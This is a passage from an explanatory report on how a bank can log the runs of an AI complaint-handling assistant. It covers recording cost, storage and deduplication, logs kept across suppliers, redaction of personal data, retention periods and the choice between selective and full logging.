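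Baltes and colleagues also recommend testing an open model alongside the commercial one. The bank could store its own copy of the open model, which no provider can retire or change. If the bank repeats its test in two years and the commercial model scores worse while the open model scores as before, the test procedure is unlikely to be the reason.

### What full records cost

Recording takes almost no time. Chawla and Koul measured 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes per recorded step. They also timed calls to a small real model, which averaged 3.14 seconds over 50 calls with recording on and 3.05 seconds over 50 calls with it off, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

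Storage varies much more. Yu and colleagues gave the eight toolkits the same ten tasks, in which an agent answered questions about 600 kilobytes of documents. The toolkits that stored anything and answered every question correctly used between 0.32 and 5.10 megabytes to record one task. Size was a poor guide to completeness, because the conversation could be rebuilt from a record of 0.33 megabytes and from the largest record, but not from the smallest.

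Much of the difference in size comes from storing the same text repeatedly. Some toolkits save the entire conversation again at every step, and one of them produced 323 megabytes of records after checking a 2-kilobyte file 200 times. When Yu and colleagues stored each block of text only once, the records shrank to between about a fifth and a thirty-third of their original size, and the conversations that could be recovered before could still be recovered.

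For 100,000 complaints a year, records of 0.33 megabytes each would take up 33 gigabytes, and records of 5.10 megabytes each would take up 510 gigabytes. A bank can afford to store either amount, but not to have staff read every record. At five minutes per record, that would take more than 8,000 hours a year, the work of about five people. One run in Nakajima's example, an investigation of three companies, produced 671 events, far more than a complaint would. Staff need a way to choose which records to read. They could start with complaints that a person relabelled, then compare cases that got the same label by different routes.

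### Logs that several companies hold

The bank's record does not cover what happens inside its suppliers' systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that when several agents work together, whoever operates the software that coordinates them should keep the audit trail coherent across organisations. Here that operator is the bank, because its own software calls the search tool, the model and the case system. The bank can attach the same run number to every call in a run and use it to match entries in different logs later. It cannot rely on times alone because, as Pustozerova and colleagues warn, the clocks of separate systems may disagree.

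A supplier may also delete its copy first. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing. Such an agreement protects the bank's customers but leaves the bank with the only copy. If a customer complained in January about Tuesday's label, the supplier would probably have no record of it.

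### Personal data and how long to keep it

Full logs hold personal data, so Chawla and Koul remove secrets and personal details before the software writes anything to disk. This limits the damage from a leak, but it can also remove evidence of what caused a fault. If the assistant treated customers differently because of their names, a log without names could not show it.

Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report contain a redacted log, while the organisation keeps the complete log and gives it to investigators on request. Pustozerova and colleagues add a security reason for redacting what is shared: an attacker might cause an incident just to make a company disclose confidential information in its report. Few people at the bank should have access to the complete log, but someone must, because privacy rules that limit access can hamper an investigation, as they did at Anthropic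 in 2025.

There is no single right retention period. Pustozerova and colleagues think the AI Act's six-month minimum may be too short for an attack that builds up gradually, because records of the early steps could be lost before anyone recognises it. But keeping everything for years conflicts with data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs. Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for a set period and extending it when someone opens an investigation. They would also allow longer periods for riskier uses, such as helping people make financial decisions.

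Deletion is harder if the bank saves space by storing each block of text once, because many customers' records will then point to the same copy of the complaints policy. Yu and colleagues note that the software must delete a block only when no remaining record uses it. Removing only a customer's pointer to her own complaint would leave the text on disk.

### Reasoning text is a lead

Logs of reasoning models may include the model's written reasoning, or a summary of it. Ezell and colleagues value this text because it can expose a false assumption or an undesirable plan, even though it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

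For the rent complaint, the reasoning summary pointed to the policy, but replacing the policy barely changed the failure rate. The summary was still worth keeping because it suggested what to test. The bank should record a cause as confirmed only when changing it changes the failure rate.

### Selective or full logging

ISO/IEC's draft supports selective logging. It bases the choice of events on risk, and warns that logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down. Privacy is an even better reason to log selectively when an assistant reads about customers' debts, because a leak cannot expose data the bank never stored. Shorter logs are also easier to review.

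Choosing what to log is difficult because, as the same draft states, developers cannot fully know what is important until the system is running. If the bank stored full records only for complaints marked "escalate", it would have no full record of the rent complaint, because the assistant had misjudged it as unimportant. Storing a random tenth of all records would probably have missed it too, and rerunning the complaint would not recover the details of Tuesday's run.

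Full logging is therefore the better choice for any output that affects a customer, at least until the time for finding and disputing errors has passed. Even with full logging, the bank can immediately delete duplicates and intermediate files that software can rebuild. Yu and colleagues distinguish these from a model's outputs and the results of its tool calls, which may be impossible to obtain again. Low-stakes uses, such as drafting internal notes, need much less logging.

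After that period, the bank could delete most of the full records and keep those linked to a departure. It should also keep a random sample of correct runs, with personal details removed where possible. If last year's policy turns up in eight of the next ten misjudged complaints, the bank will need that sample to check how often the policy also turns up in complaints the assistant labelled correctly. If that figure is also 80%, the policy doesn't look like the cause.
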